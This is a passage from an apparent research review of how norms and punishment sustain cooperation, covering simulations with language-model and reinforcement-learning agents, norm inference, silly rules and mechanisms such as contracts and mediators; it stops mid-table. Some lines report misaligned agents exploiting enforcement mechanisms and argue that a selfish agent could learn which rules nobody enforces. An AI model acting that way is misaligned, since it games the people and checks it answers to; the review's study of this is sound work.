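The political scientist Robert Axelrod called a rule of this kind a metanorm in 1986. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of how well language models understand metanorms, describes them as governing shared expectations about who will sanction, how, and in what relationships. Axelrod simulated agents that differed in boldness, which made them more likely to cheat, and vengefulness, which made them more likely to punish. Agents that scored more points left more copies of themselves. At first, punishment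 made boldness a disadvantage, but then vengeful agents became rarer because they lost points by punishing, and cheating returned. When agents also punished those who ignored cheating, the norm could last if there was enough vengefulness at the start.

In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson described how one type of agent could punish at every level. Their "moralists" cooperate and punish defectors, anyone who fails to punish a defector, and anyone who fails to punish such a non-punisher. Their paper's title refers to "the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else)" because moralists, once common, can sustain almost any rule. In the group of ten, a member whom all nine others punish loses 18 points, so she would follow a rule that required everyone to throw away 4 points per round, even though it benefits nobody. As Anagnou and Salge note, historical accident then determines which customs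 a group enforces.

In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents running Llama 3 70B act out such strategies at shared meals. Diners split the bill equally, so ordering the expensive dish counted as defecting. Some agents were moralists, some punished only defectors, some cooperated but never punished, and some defected until somebody punished them. After each of ten meals, the agents could switch to a more successful agent's strategy.

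When the researchers let the model decide the size of the punishment, agents who defected until punished took over, whether two or three of the eight agents started with that strategy. When a punishment took three or six times as much from its target as from the punisher, this strategy died out, and only moralists and ordinary punishers remained. The researchers ran each condition only once. Because they told every agent which strategy to follow and used a formula to decide when agents switched, the result confirms that the model can carry out such strategies reliably, but doesn't show that it would choose to punish.

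### A cheap institution for a harder problem

A group can avoid some of these difficulties by paying a specialist to do the punishing, but members could then free-ride by not paying, and the specialist could take bribes. *Julie Lie-Panis on Guarding the Guardians* describes a mathematical model she developed with colleagues in which reputation solves both problems. In the model, people decide whether to trust others they do not know well, and those they trust can return the favour or cheat. Others observe only some of these choices. People can also contribute to an institution that watches for cheating and punishes it.

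The threat of losing a good reputation can persuade people to pay for an inspector even when it is too weak to stop them from cheating. Suppose a good reputation is worth 10 points in future dealings, and cheating gains 4 points but others notice it only one time in five. The expected loss from cheating is 2 points, less than the gain, so people cheat. Now suppose an inspector costs each member 1 point and everyone can see who has paid. Refusing to pay would save 1 point but lose 10, so people pay. If the inspector raises the chance of noticing a cheater to one half, the expected loss from cheating rises to 5 points, more than the gain, and people stop cheating.

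Lie-Panis describes how Japanese mountain villages in the Tokugawa era hired "detectives" to patrol the common forests on horseback. The whole village could watch a few detectives, which was not possible with dozens of households spread over a large forest. This solution works only if inspectors detect enough of the cheating. If the inspector in the numerical example raised the chance of detection only to 30 percent, the expected loss from cheating would be 3, and people would pay the fee and go on cheating.

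People must also care enough about their future reputation. Lie-Panis cites Robert Putnam's study of the regional governments that Italy created in 1970. They had identical powers but worked well in much of the north and badly in much of the south. This fits the model, though north and south differed in many ways besides people's willingness to cooperate.

### What language models do when they can punish

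Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether groups of models could develop a norm of generosity. Twelve agents running the same model started with 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds, they met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never give anything back to its donor. But donors saw how much the recipient had given when it was last a donor, and could trace the chain of earlier gifts back up to three rounds. After each game, the six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Each run lasted ten generations.

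Refusing to give to a miser punishes the miser and saves the donor the gift, but it can ruin the donor's own reputation if later partners see only that it gave nothing. A stable norm therefore has to treat such a refusal as justified. Second-order free-riding is also possible, because agents who give to everyone do as well as those who check a recipient's reputation first, as long as everyone is generous. If these indiscriminate givers become common, misers can exploit them.

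Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times with each of three models from 2024. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous in three runs but not in the other two. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its units in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two, which suggests that a small difference at the start can decide the outcome. GPT-4o agents became less generous in every run. Several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became more generous for a while, but then their generosity collapsed.

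In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude groups ended up richer on average than without this option, although they punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters. If that figure covers all five runs, it amounts to about four punishments in some 7,200 encounters. So few punishments are very unlikely to have caused the increase directly. The threat of punishment may have caused it, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But results varied so much between runs that the increase could also be due to chance. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of encounters and became much poorer, while GPT-4o agents punished in 1.7 percent and their results changed little.

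It is also unclear whether the successful groups selected for generosity. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Claude may simply write more generous strategies whenever it revises old ones, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. The fixed end matters less because the agents did not know the number of rounds.

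*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted Axelrod's game for seven GPT-4 agents. The prompt assigned each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness. Each agent could take a test, which earned about 50 points, or cheat and earn about 30 more. The agents then discussed the scores, which showed who had cheated. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

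The researchers ran ten games with agents that were both bold and vengeful. In two of them, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents that punished cheating because they judged that those agents were disrupting order. In two other games, cheaters retaliated when an honest agent punished a fellow cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues regard this as a metanorm that arose spontaneously. It is the reverse of Axelrod's because it protects cheating, but it fits Boyd and Richerson's conclusion that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In another experiment, where the agents' personalities were written as free text and evolved, cheating remained common in one trial but soon died out in two others.

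### Models that avoid the group with sanctions

In these experiments, the agents could not choose whether to live under sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents this choice, following a 2006 experiment with people. Seven agents running the same model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed.

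In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The prompts explained the rules but gave agents no goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
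| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The five lowest rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and most of them often avoided the group with sanctions. One o1-mini agent explained that without a way to enforce cooperation, its best strategy was to contribute nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

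The results for o3-mini complicate this conclusion. It is the only model the researchers tested with different amounts of reasoning, and its contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 with more reasoning. At medium effort, it always chose the group with sanctions. Differences in training could therefore explain much of the gap between the two kinds of model. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run because those runs were expensive.

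More sanctioning did not always make a group better off. High-effort o3-mini agents had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards among the models, but they earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. GPT-4o almost never punished. The most cooperative models reached high contributions without much punishment, so it is hard to say whether they would have punished a persistent free-rider.

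All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and the 2026 studies have conflicting results on whether punishment works at all among language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding punishment to a similar game did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. The agents aimed more of their punishment at those who contributed more. People who free-ride sometimes punish high contributors in revenge, but among the agents, receiving punishment in one round was almost unrelated to punishing in the next. Where the pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

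*Bias Cascade* (2026), by contrast, reports that an initial round of punishment raised contributions, which then stayed higher without further punishment. We would expect this if the threat of punishment were enough to sustain them. However, the test counted any increase as a success, so it gives little idea of how strong the effect was. Agents can also misuse the power to punish. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors.

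### Could defectors take over?

To test whether a norm can resist invasion, researchers would have to let a group establish cooperation, add agents that always defect, and count how many it takes to bring cooperation down. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran this kind of test on conventions, adding agents that always chose a different letter from the one the group had settled on. Vallinder and Hughes, Horiguchi and colleagues, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not add defectors in this way, and all the agents in any one of their groups ran on the same model.

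In the donor game, less generous agents could appear whenever newcomers wrote their strategies. In the best Claude run, survivors tended to be increasingly generous in six of the ten generations, which suggests some resistance to free-riders. In the best GPT-4o run, this happened in only two, and average donations fell from one generation to the next. In the dining experiment, one group started with a quarter of its agents defecting until punished. These agents had taken over the group by the second meal when the model set the penalties, but died out when the researchers set higher ones. A single punishment made them cooperate for good, so they were easier to deter than true defectors.

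Any such test should also vary what agents can find out about each other. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents new identifiers in every round and did not let them exchange messages, so no agent could keep or share a blacklist. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory, a few agents who always defect do the most damage under these conditions, at least in large groups. A group of seven may be too small to show this effect.

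## How agents learn which norms are in force

A newcomer that doesn't know a group's norms will break them by accident and may punish the wrong agents. Often nobody states the norms, so the newcomer has to infer them from what others do. Once it follows them, the next newcomer has one more example to learn from. Greif made this kind of learning one of his conditions for an institution to last.

### Inferring rules from behaviour

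In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn norms by watching. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river and gain points by eating apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory and a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer.

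A norm in this world is a rule that classifies any history of behaviour as compliant or not. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 percent polluted has to clean it within 20 steps. Combining such conditions produced 68 candidate norms.

The newcomer initially considers each candidate unlikely. It assumes that all the others follow the same norms nearly all the time while pursuing their own interests, and that they already know what the norms are. For each candidate, it then does the following:

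1. It works out how likely the agent it is watching would be to take each possible action, with and without the norm.
2. It observes what the agent does.
3. It raises its belief in the norm if the action was more likely with the norm than without it, and lowers its belief otherwise.
4. It obeys the norm once its belief passes a threshold.

Suppose the newcomer gives a 5 percent chance to a norm against taking apples from others' territory. It sees a hungry agent walk past apples on a neighbour's plot. Without the norm, an agent would do this only 20 percent of the time. With the norm, it would do so 95 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, divides the probability of "norm and walks past" by the total probability of "walks past":

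(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.0475 / 0.2375 = 0.20.

If the newcomer keeps watching, its belief changes as follows:

| What the newcomer sees | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| First agent walks past | 20% |
| Second agent walks past | 54% |
| Third agent walks past | 85% |
| Fourth agent walks past | 96% |
| Fifth agent takes the apples | 63% |

The newcomer learns quickly because it assumes that norms are shared, which lets it combine evidence from different agents. If it thought each agent might have a private rule, it would have learned only that each of the first four had a 20 percent chance of following one. An agent's behavior is evidence of a norm only if the agent was tempted to break it. An agent that walks past a bare patch of ground reveals nothing, since it would have done so with or without a norm.

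In the main test, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learn by trial and error from rewards needed millions. However, its average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner reached only 40 percent. Farmers had to run after their cleaner to pay and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

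The newcomer also accepted many rules that were not real norms. By the end it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent polluted. No agent had ever moved in such conditions, but only because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty. The newcomer also accepted overlapping rules, because it judged each candidate separately and didn't consider that another norm might already explain what it saw.

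### When norms are not shared

The method can go wrong if the newcomer's assumption is false. With the numbers above, the newcomer's belief in the norm rises in the long run if more than about 64 percent of the choices it sees respect the norm. Suppose the orchard contains two communities that look alike, and only one of them respects territory. If that community makes up 70 percent of the population, about 73 percent of choices respect the norm, so the newcomer concludes that the norm binds everyone and regards members of the other community as violators. If the communities are equally large, about 58 percent of choices respect the norm, so the newcomer concludes that there is no such norm and offends half the people it meets. Candidate rules can refer to visible roles, so the method can handle groups that look different, but not groups that differ only in what they believe.

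Agents can also create norms by wrongly assuming that some already exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three newcomers together without any experienced agents. Each assumed that the others knew the norms, though none existed. The newcomers tried out candidate norms for a few steps at a time, more often choosing those they thought likelier to be in force. When one happened to follow a rule, the others became more confident in it and tried it more often. The group eventually agreed on several norms. Many of these were useless, because the agents were built to obey any norm they believed in, whether or not it helped anyone.

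Whether norms survive a change of members depends on how often newcomers can see them in use. In another experiment, six agents died at staggered times, and a newcomer with the same role replaced each one. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because all the others constantly demonstrated it. Agents did not reliably pass on the obligations even when they lived for 600 steps, and the whole group eventually forgot duties that all its experienced members had known. A new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The agents were also trying out norms for ten steps at a time, so they sometimes abandoned a duty halfway through, which left even less for others to see.

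### Learning from public punishments

Punishment can show agents directly what a group forbids. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent has access to a record of all punishments in the group, as drivers would if dashboard cameras reported every honk to a shared database. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees another doing.

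An agent receives a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it predicts that the group would not. It gets no bonus for complying, but it learns to comply to avoid punishment. A first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards deducts 10 points and removes the agent for another 25 steps.

In one test, agents could plant red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of the field it covered. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, but all of them would rather eat than plant, so they had to agree on a colour and get each other to plant it. Groups with the classifier concentrated more on a single colour than groups without the bonus, and earned more even after subtracting the reward they lost to punishment. Both kinds of group punished about equally often,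 so the gain came from punishing differently.

Chance events early on again determined which norm a group adopted. If agents happened to plant blue berries at first and punish those who didn't plant, their classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. Some groups settled on blue permanently, even though every agent preferred red or green.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first but then lost most of the gain. The researchers could not establish why. One possible explanation is that once everyone complied, the classifiers had no more violations to learn from, so they forgot what the group punished and the bad behaviour returned. As Section 3 described, nobody tests a threat while everyone complies, so a learner that relies on recent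 examples may forget the threat.

Agents that could learn only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than agents without the classifier, but not as well as agents with the public record. Human groups differ in how they punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* takes this variation as a sign that people can learn a society's enforcement rules, and studies whether they do so by watching others punish.

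### Why pointless rules may be useful

An agent deciding whether to rely on a group needs to know whether members will enforce the norms that matter, but serious violations may be too rare to show this. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argued that "silly rules" can provide the missing evidence. A rule is silly in their sense if breaking it does no direct material harm to anyone, however much the rule means to the people who follow it.

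The Awá are hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke and decorate them only with dark feathers. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine of them. When one man made longer arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him. A visitor who sees the mockery learns that the Awá enforce their rules, without having to wait to see how they respond to a theft.

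In their model, a group has 100 members, some of whom punish every violation while the rest never punish. Members meet in pairs, and in each meeting an outsider has a chance to break a rule against one of them, the victim. The outsider complies only if the other member, the bystander, is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim gains or loses nothing either way. Leaving aside what punishers lose by punishing, staying in the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers.

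Members estimate the share of punishers in their group from the punishers and non-punishers they have met. Suppose a member's belief is as firm as if she had met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers her estimate only from 60 to 59 percent. But suppose a shock makes her belief only as firm as if she had met 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. The same meeting then lowers her estimate from 60 to 40 percent, and she may leave a group that is worth staying in. Silly rules let her observe more bystanders without risking a loss each time.

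The researchers simulated such a shock in groups where 60 percent of members were punishers. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and punishers lost little by signaling that they were willing to punish, about three quarters of the groups survived the whole simulation, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When only 40 percent were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members because they would have lost more by staying.

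Having many silly rules can leave punishers worse off if signalling reduces their payoffs too much. If signalling takes 0.02 from a punisher's payoff in each interaction, and she meets nine silly rules for every important one, she loses 0.2 per important interaction. She is the victim in only half of the important interactions and gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average when she is, so her expected gain is just 0.1. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when signalling reduced payoffs by this amount.

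The argument also assumes that punishers enforce every rule. A group might mock anyone with the wrong feathers but ignore fraud, and a newcomer who took the mockery as a sign that fraud is punished would be misled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worry that if many machines join a human group and ignore its silly rules, people may find it harder to tell whether the group still enforces the rules that matter.

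### Practice at punishing

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another benefit of silly rules in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Eight agents at a time learned by trial and error to gather berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, reducing the value of all further berries to 1 point. The delay made it hard for an agent to work out which berry had harmed it.

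The researchers compared groups with no taboos, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent broke a taboo, the others saw it change colour. A punished agent lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the target had broken a taboo and lost 20 otherwise.

Agents avoided the poison better when eating it was taboo, because the punishment came soon after the mistake. They did better still when a second, pointless taboo was added. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice agents got at punishing. An agent that has learned to chase and hit violators of one taboo can do the same for any other, although it has to learn to avoid each berry separately. Once agents punished reliably, others learned faster to avoid the poison.

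An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), reports that the extra taboo increased the group's total score only in the middle stages of learning. Even a correct punishment lowered that total by 20 points, and punishing an innocent agent lowered it by 55. Some groups with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, but no group that also had the silly taboo did. The researchers chose the taboos and built in the reward for correct punishment, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce rules they are given, not how rules arise.

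These agents had to learn everything from scratch, even how to move. A language model can already recognise a violation once it knows the rule, so it probably needs the practice less. But it still has to find out which rules a particular group enforces. Researchers have since used silly rules mainly to test this ability, because a model can't have learned an invented rule in training.

### Who decides what counts as a violation

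Even members who are willing to punish may disagree about what to punish. In the group of ten from section 5, three punishers were enough to deter a violation. Suppose the nine potential punishers hold five different views of which act is wrong, with at most two members holding each view. No act would then have the three punishers needed to deter it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both studies of silly rules, and the political scientist Barry Weingast proposed in 2012 that law solves this problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sets out their theory. Hadfield and Weingast ask why ordinary people punish and how they come to punish the same acts, whereas most theorists of norms ask why people comply. They focus on punishment because self-interested people will avoid whatever others reliably punish. They argue that people come to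 punish the same acts through a classification institution, which sorts behaviour into punishable and not punishable for the whole group.

In a small band, agreement on which acts count as violations can emerge from talk around the fire. As a group grows, its members have more varied backgrounds and meet more unfamiliar situations, so they need an identifiable source that can settle disagreements. A source that the group treats as settling what counts as a violation is a classification authority. It does not need power to enforce its decisions. In medieval Iceland, an official called the lawspeaker declared the law and juries could declare a man an outlaw, but there were no public enforcers. Private citizens had to shun outlaws and could seize their property.

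An authority of this kind works like the traffic light in section 2. Each member punishes what the authority condemns because she expects the others to do the same. According to Hadfield and Weingast, an authority can sustain this expectation only if it has certain "legal attributes", including clarity, stability, generality, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. Legal philosophers have long valued these as parts of the rule of law, but in this theory they matter because people would otherwise stop coordinating on the authority's decisions. For example, if a ruling is unclear, two people may read it differently and again punish different acts.

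An authority can also change a norm for everyone at once, as the new laws in section 2 did, so people don't have to notice gradually that others have started punishing something new. The theory has a less settled explanation of why anyone would take on the burden of punishing. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that people punish to signal that they still support the order and so help prevent its collapse, but the Knight essay calls the question open.

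### Finding out whom others listen to

A newcomer may encounter several sources that all claim authority. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language-model agent could tell which one its neighbours followed. The agent joined a farming village called Skymeadow and was told to "be a good citizen". Chieftains announced which crop everyone should harvest. The other villagers ran fixed programs and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong crop.

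The researchers gave the agent a "normative module", a component that directs its attention to norms. Before acting, the agent predicts which actions the villagers would criticise and which actions each chieftain would criticise. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgments match the villagers'. Suppose three chieftains start with equal weight, and the agent halves a chieftain's weight after every mismatch. If one chieftain matches three times in a row while the others never do, the weights become 1, 1/8 and 1/8, so the first has 80 percent of the total.

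When the village had several chieftains, the agent with the module harvested the right crop at least 90 percent of the time in every setting, while the same model without it often failed to settle on that crop. In another test, the village had a single chieftain whom everyone ignored. The agent with the module wrongly followed him when there was only one other villager, but almost never when there were five. Without the module, the agent often kept obeying him even as the villagers criticised it for this.

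In principle, an agent could have done well in this village just by copying its neighbours. Knowing whom they follow helps more when the rule changes, because the agent can switch as soon as the chieftain announces a new crop. The villagers also never changed their minds about whom to follow. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study in depth why agents would comply or punish.

### What language models can read

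The Knight essay defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Sarkar and colleagues define it more broadly, to include having an incentive to comply and to punish others.

A person who arrives in an unfamiliar community can work out what is acceptable there by watching. In the talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) contrasts this ability with learning a list of norms. Hadfield's example is an image generator that had apparently learned that it is bad to draw only white men, and so produced inappropriate pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have asked what the pictures were for.

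Training can also leave a model with outdated norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of training on children's stories, which may reflect ideas about parenting that parents have since abandoned. Some developers try to reduce this problem by relying on the model's judgment. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models distinguishes predictable rules from judgment that can adapt to new situations. A model with good judgment should in principle cope better when norms change. But it cannot work out a group's arbitrary norms by judgment alone, so it would still have to observe the group.

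*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models learn which norms are in force. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two other models debating difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only with agents that followed a hidden norm, and otherwise answered "No response." The researchers invented 48 of these norms, including writing more than 400 words and replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Newcomers that followed the norm got more questions right, so they had a reason to learn it.

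Newcomers that could only look back at the last ten debates mostly failed, even with the much stronger Claude Sonnet. They did better with a normative module, which inferred the norm and edited their answers to fit it. The researchers tried several designs, including one that compared accepted answers with rejected ones. Their performance varied considerably with the kind of norm and the underlying model.

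The agents also copied habits that were not norms. In one test, the norm required a particular symbol, but the established agents also had unenforced habits, such as using a triangle and the invented word "velmish". One newcomer concluded that every response had to contain all of them. The better a model followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied. Agents designed to attend to sanctions copied fewer habits, but the copying persisted even when the researchers penalised it.

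Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner made a similar mistake, though it worked quite differently. A newcomer often can't tell a norm from a habit just by watching agents who comply. If the established agents always use both the symbol and the triangle, the newcomer can find out which one matters only by leaving one out and seeing whether they still answer. They might refuse, so copying everything can be safer when unnecessary copying carries no penalty. When it does carry a penalty, a competent newcomer should be willing to experiment. Wynn and colleagues controlled how often the newcomer took part instead of watching, and left letting the agent decide to later work.

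### Institutions that AI systems can consult

If agents can't reliably infer norms from behaviour, groups could give them a source to consult. The Knight essay calls for classification institutions that AI systems can understand and that work at their speed and scale. For example, a purchasing agent unsure whether a negotiating tactic counts as deception could ask such an institution before using the tactic, and other agents could consult the same ruling when deciding whether to stop dealing with that agent.

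Hadfield argues that agents can't learn which norms are in force from a written constitution alone. Phrases such as "due process" are general so that they can last, which means somebody has to decide what they require in a particular case. Even simple rules can need interpretation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) points out that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer apply once the emergency is over. One agent might decide it may now drive through, while another reports it for doing so. An institution could give both agents the same answer about whether the sign still applies.

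Hadfield's group is also comparing how AI agents learn norms with and without an authoritative source, called an "altar". In the 2025 talk, Hadfield suggested that learning norms without one is too hard, especially where there are many silly rules. Results from Skymeadow and from Wynn and colleagues' debates are consistent with this, though neither experiment compared groups with and without an institution. Hadfield co-wrote both studies, so tests by other researchers would be valuable.

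A ruling has no authority if nobody acts on it, as with the ignored laws in section 3, so agents would still have to watch whether others follow the institution's rulings.

### Knowing a norm without caring about it

An agent can know a group's norms and still break them. A confidence trickster, for example, has to know what people expect in order to exploit it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who endorse a norm, and so find compliance rewarding in itself, from those who follow it only for other reasons, such as fear of punishment. Both kinds of people may behave the same way until the threat of punishment is removed.

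Most of these experiments gave agents a reason to comply with norms as well as a way to learn them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave their agents a built-in aversion to breaking norms, and their orchard had no punishments. They defend this design by saying that developers can often make machines want to comply. Vinitsky and colleagues added a reward for punishing what the group punishes, and the newcomer in Wynn and colleagues' experiment needed the others' help. The results therefore show what agents can learn when they have a reason to comply, but little about how they would behave without one.

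Getting better at recognizing which norms are in force could make a selfish agent behave worse. On the highway in section 2, where the police ignored cars going 68 in a 65 zone, an agent that only knew the written limit might obey it. One that had also learned which drivers the police stop would know how much faster it could go without being stopped. With the same skill, it would also learn which members of a group never punish and which rules nobody enforces any more.

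Hadfield and Weingast's theory assumes that members are self-interested and comply with norms to avoid punishment. An agent therefore need not care about the norms themselves, as long as punishment matters to it. Criticism will not deter an agent that is indifferent to it, and exclusion will have little effect if the owner can replace the agent. To make such an agent comply, the group would have to penalize its owner, or the developer would have to give it a motive to obey the norms.

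## Contracts, mediators and other designed mechanisms

A designer who cannot retrain the agents or reach their owners may still be able to change the rules, information or payoffs of the game the agents play. Such a change is called a mechanism. For example, the platform where agents meet could keep records of past deals or collect penalties. Tewolde and colleagues, whose tests of language models in one-shot dilemmas appeared in section 1, then compared four mechanisms. All four leave agents free to play as they would have without them, and none adds points from outside the game.

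- **Repetition.** The same agents play each other again and again, and each sees what the others did before.
- **Reputation.** Agents get new partners every round but can see records of their partners' earlier games.
- **Mediation.** Each agent may hand its decision to a third party, the mediator, which then acts for everyone who has delegated. The mediator's plan is public, and its choice can depend on how many agents delegate.
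- **Contracting.** Agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

### A contract and a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents facing the prisoner's dilemma from section 1 sign a contract under which a lone defector pays its victim 3 points. The defector's 5 points become 2, and the victim's 0 becomes 3:

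| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is now better whatever B does, so A doesn't need to predict B's choice. Any payment above 2 would have this effect, because without the contract an agent gains 2 by defecting while the other cooperates. Both agents also have reason to sign, since each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

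A mediator can get the same result without moving any points. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

For A, delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too. The mediator lets A commit to cooperating exactly when B does, which the agents could not do in section 1.

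### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation, contracting, repetition and reputation can each sustain the payoffs of any outcome that every player strictly prefers to some equilibrium of the game. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and reputation records must also cover the partners' own past partners. "Sustain" here means that the players' strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which carrying out each threat would be in the players' interest if the situation arose.

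The proofs adapt the grim trigger strategy of section 3, using a return to the worse equilibrium as the punishment. With reputation, agents must also judge whether a past defection was justified. In the proof, an agent loses its good standing only if it defects when all its partners are in good standing, so it can punish a known defector without losing its own standing. Checking whether a defection was justified may require tracing records back indefinitely. If agents see only recent rounds, the proof establishes only that cooperation is an ordinary equilibrium, which may rest on threats that no agent would want to carry out.

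The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. As in the repeated game of section 1, agents can still all defect under any of the four mechanisms, and they can reject any contract.

### How six language models used the mechanisms

To find out which equilibrium language models would reach, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each agent to maximise its own points. The models played four social dilemmas:

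- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a three-player public goods game, in which the program multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns.

For mediation and contracting, the agents designed the mechanism themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, all of them voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal took effect if the agents chose to use it. The researchers ran each possible match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

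In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
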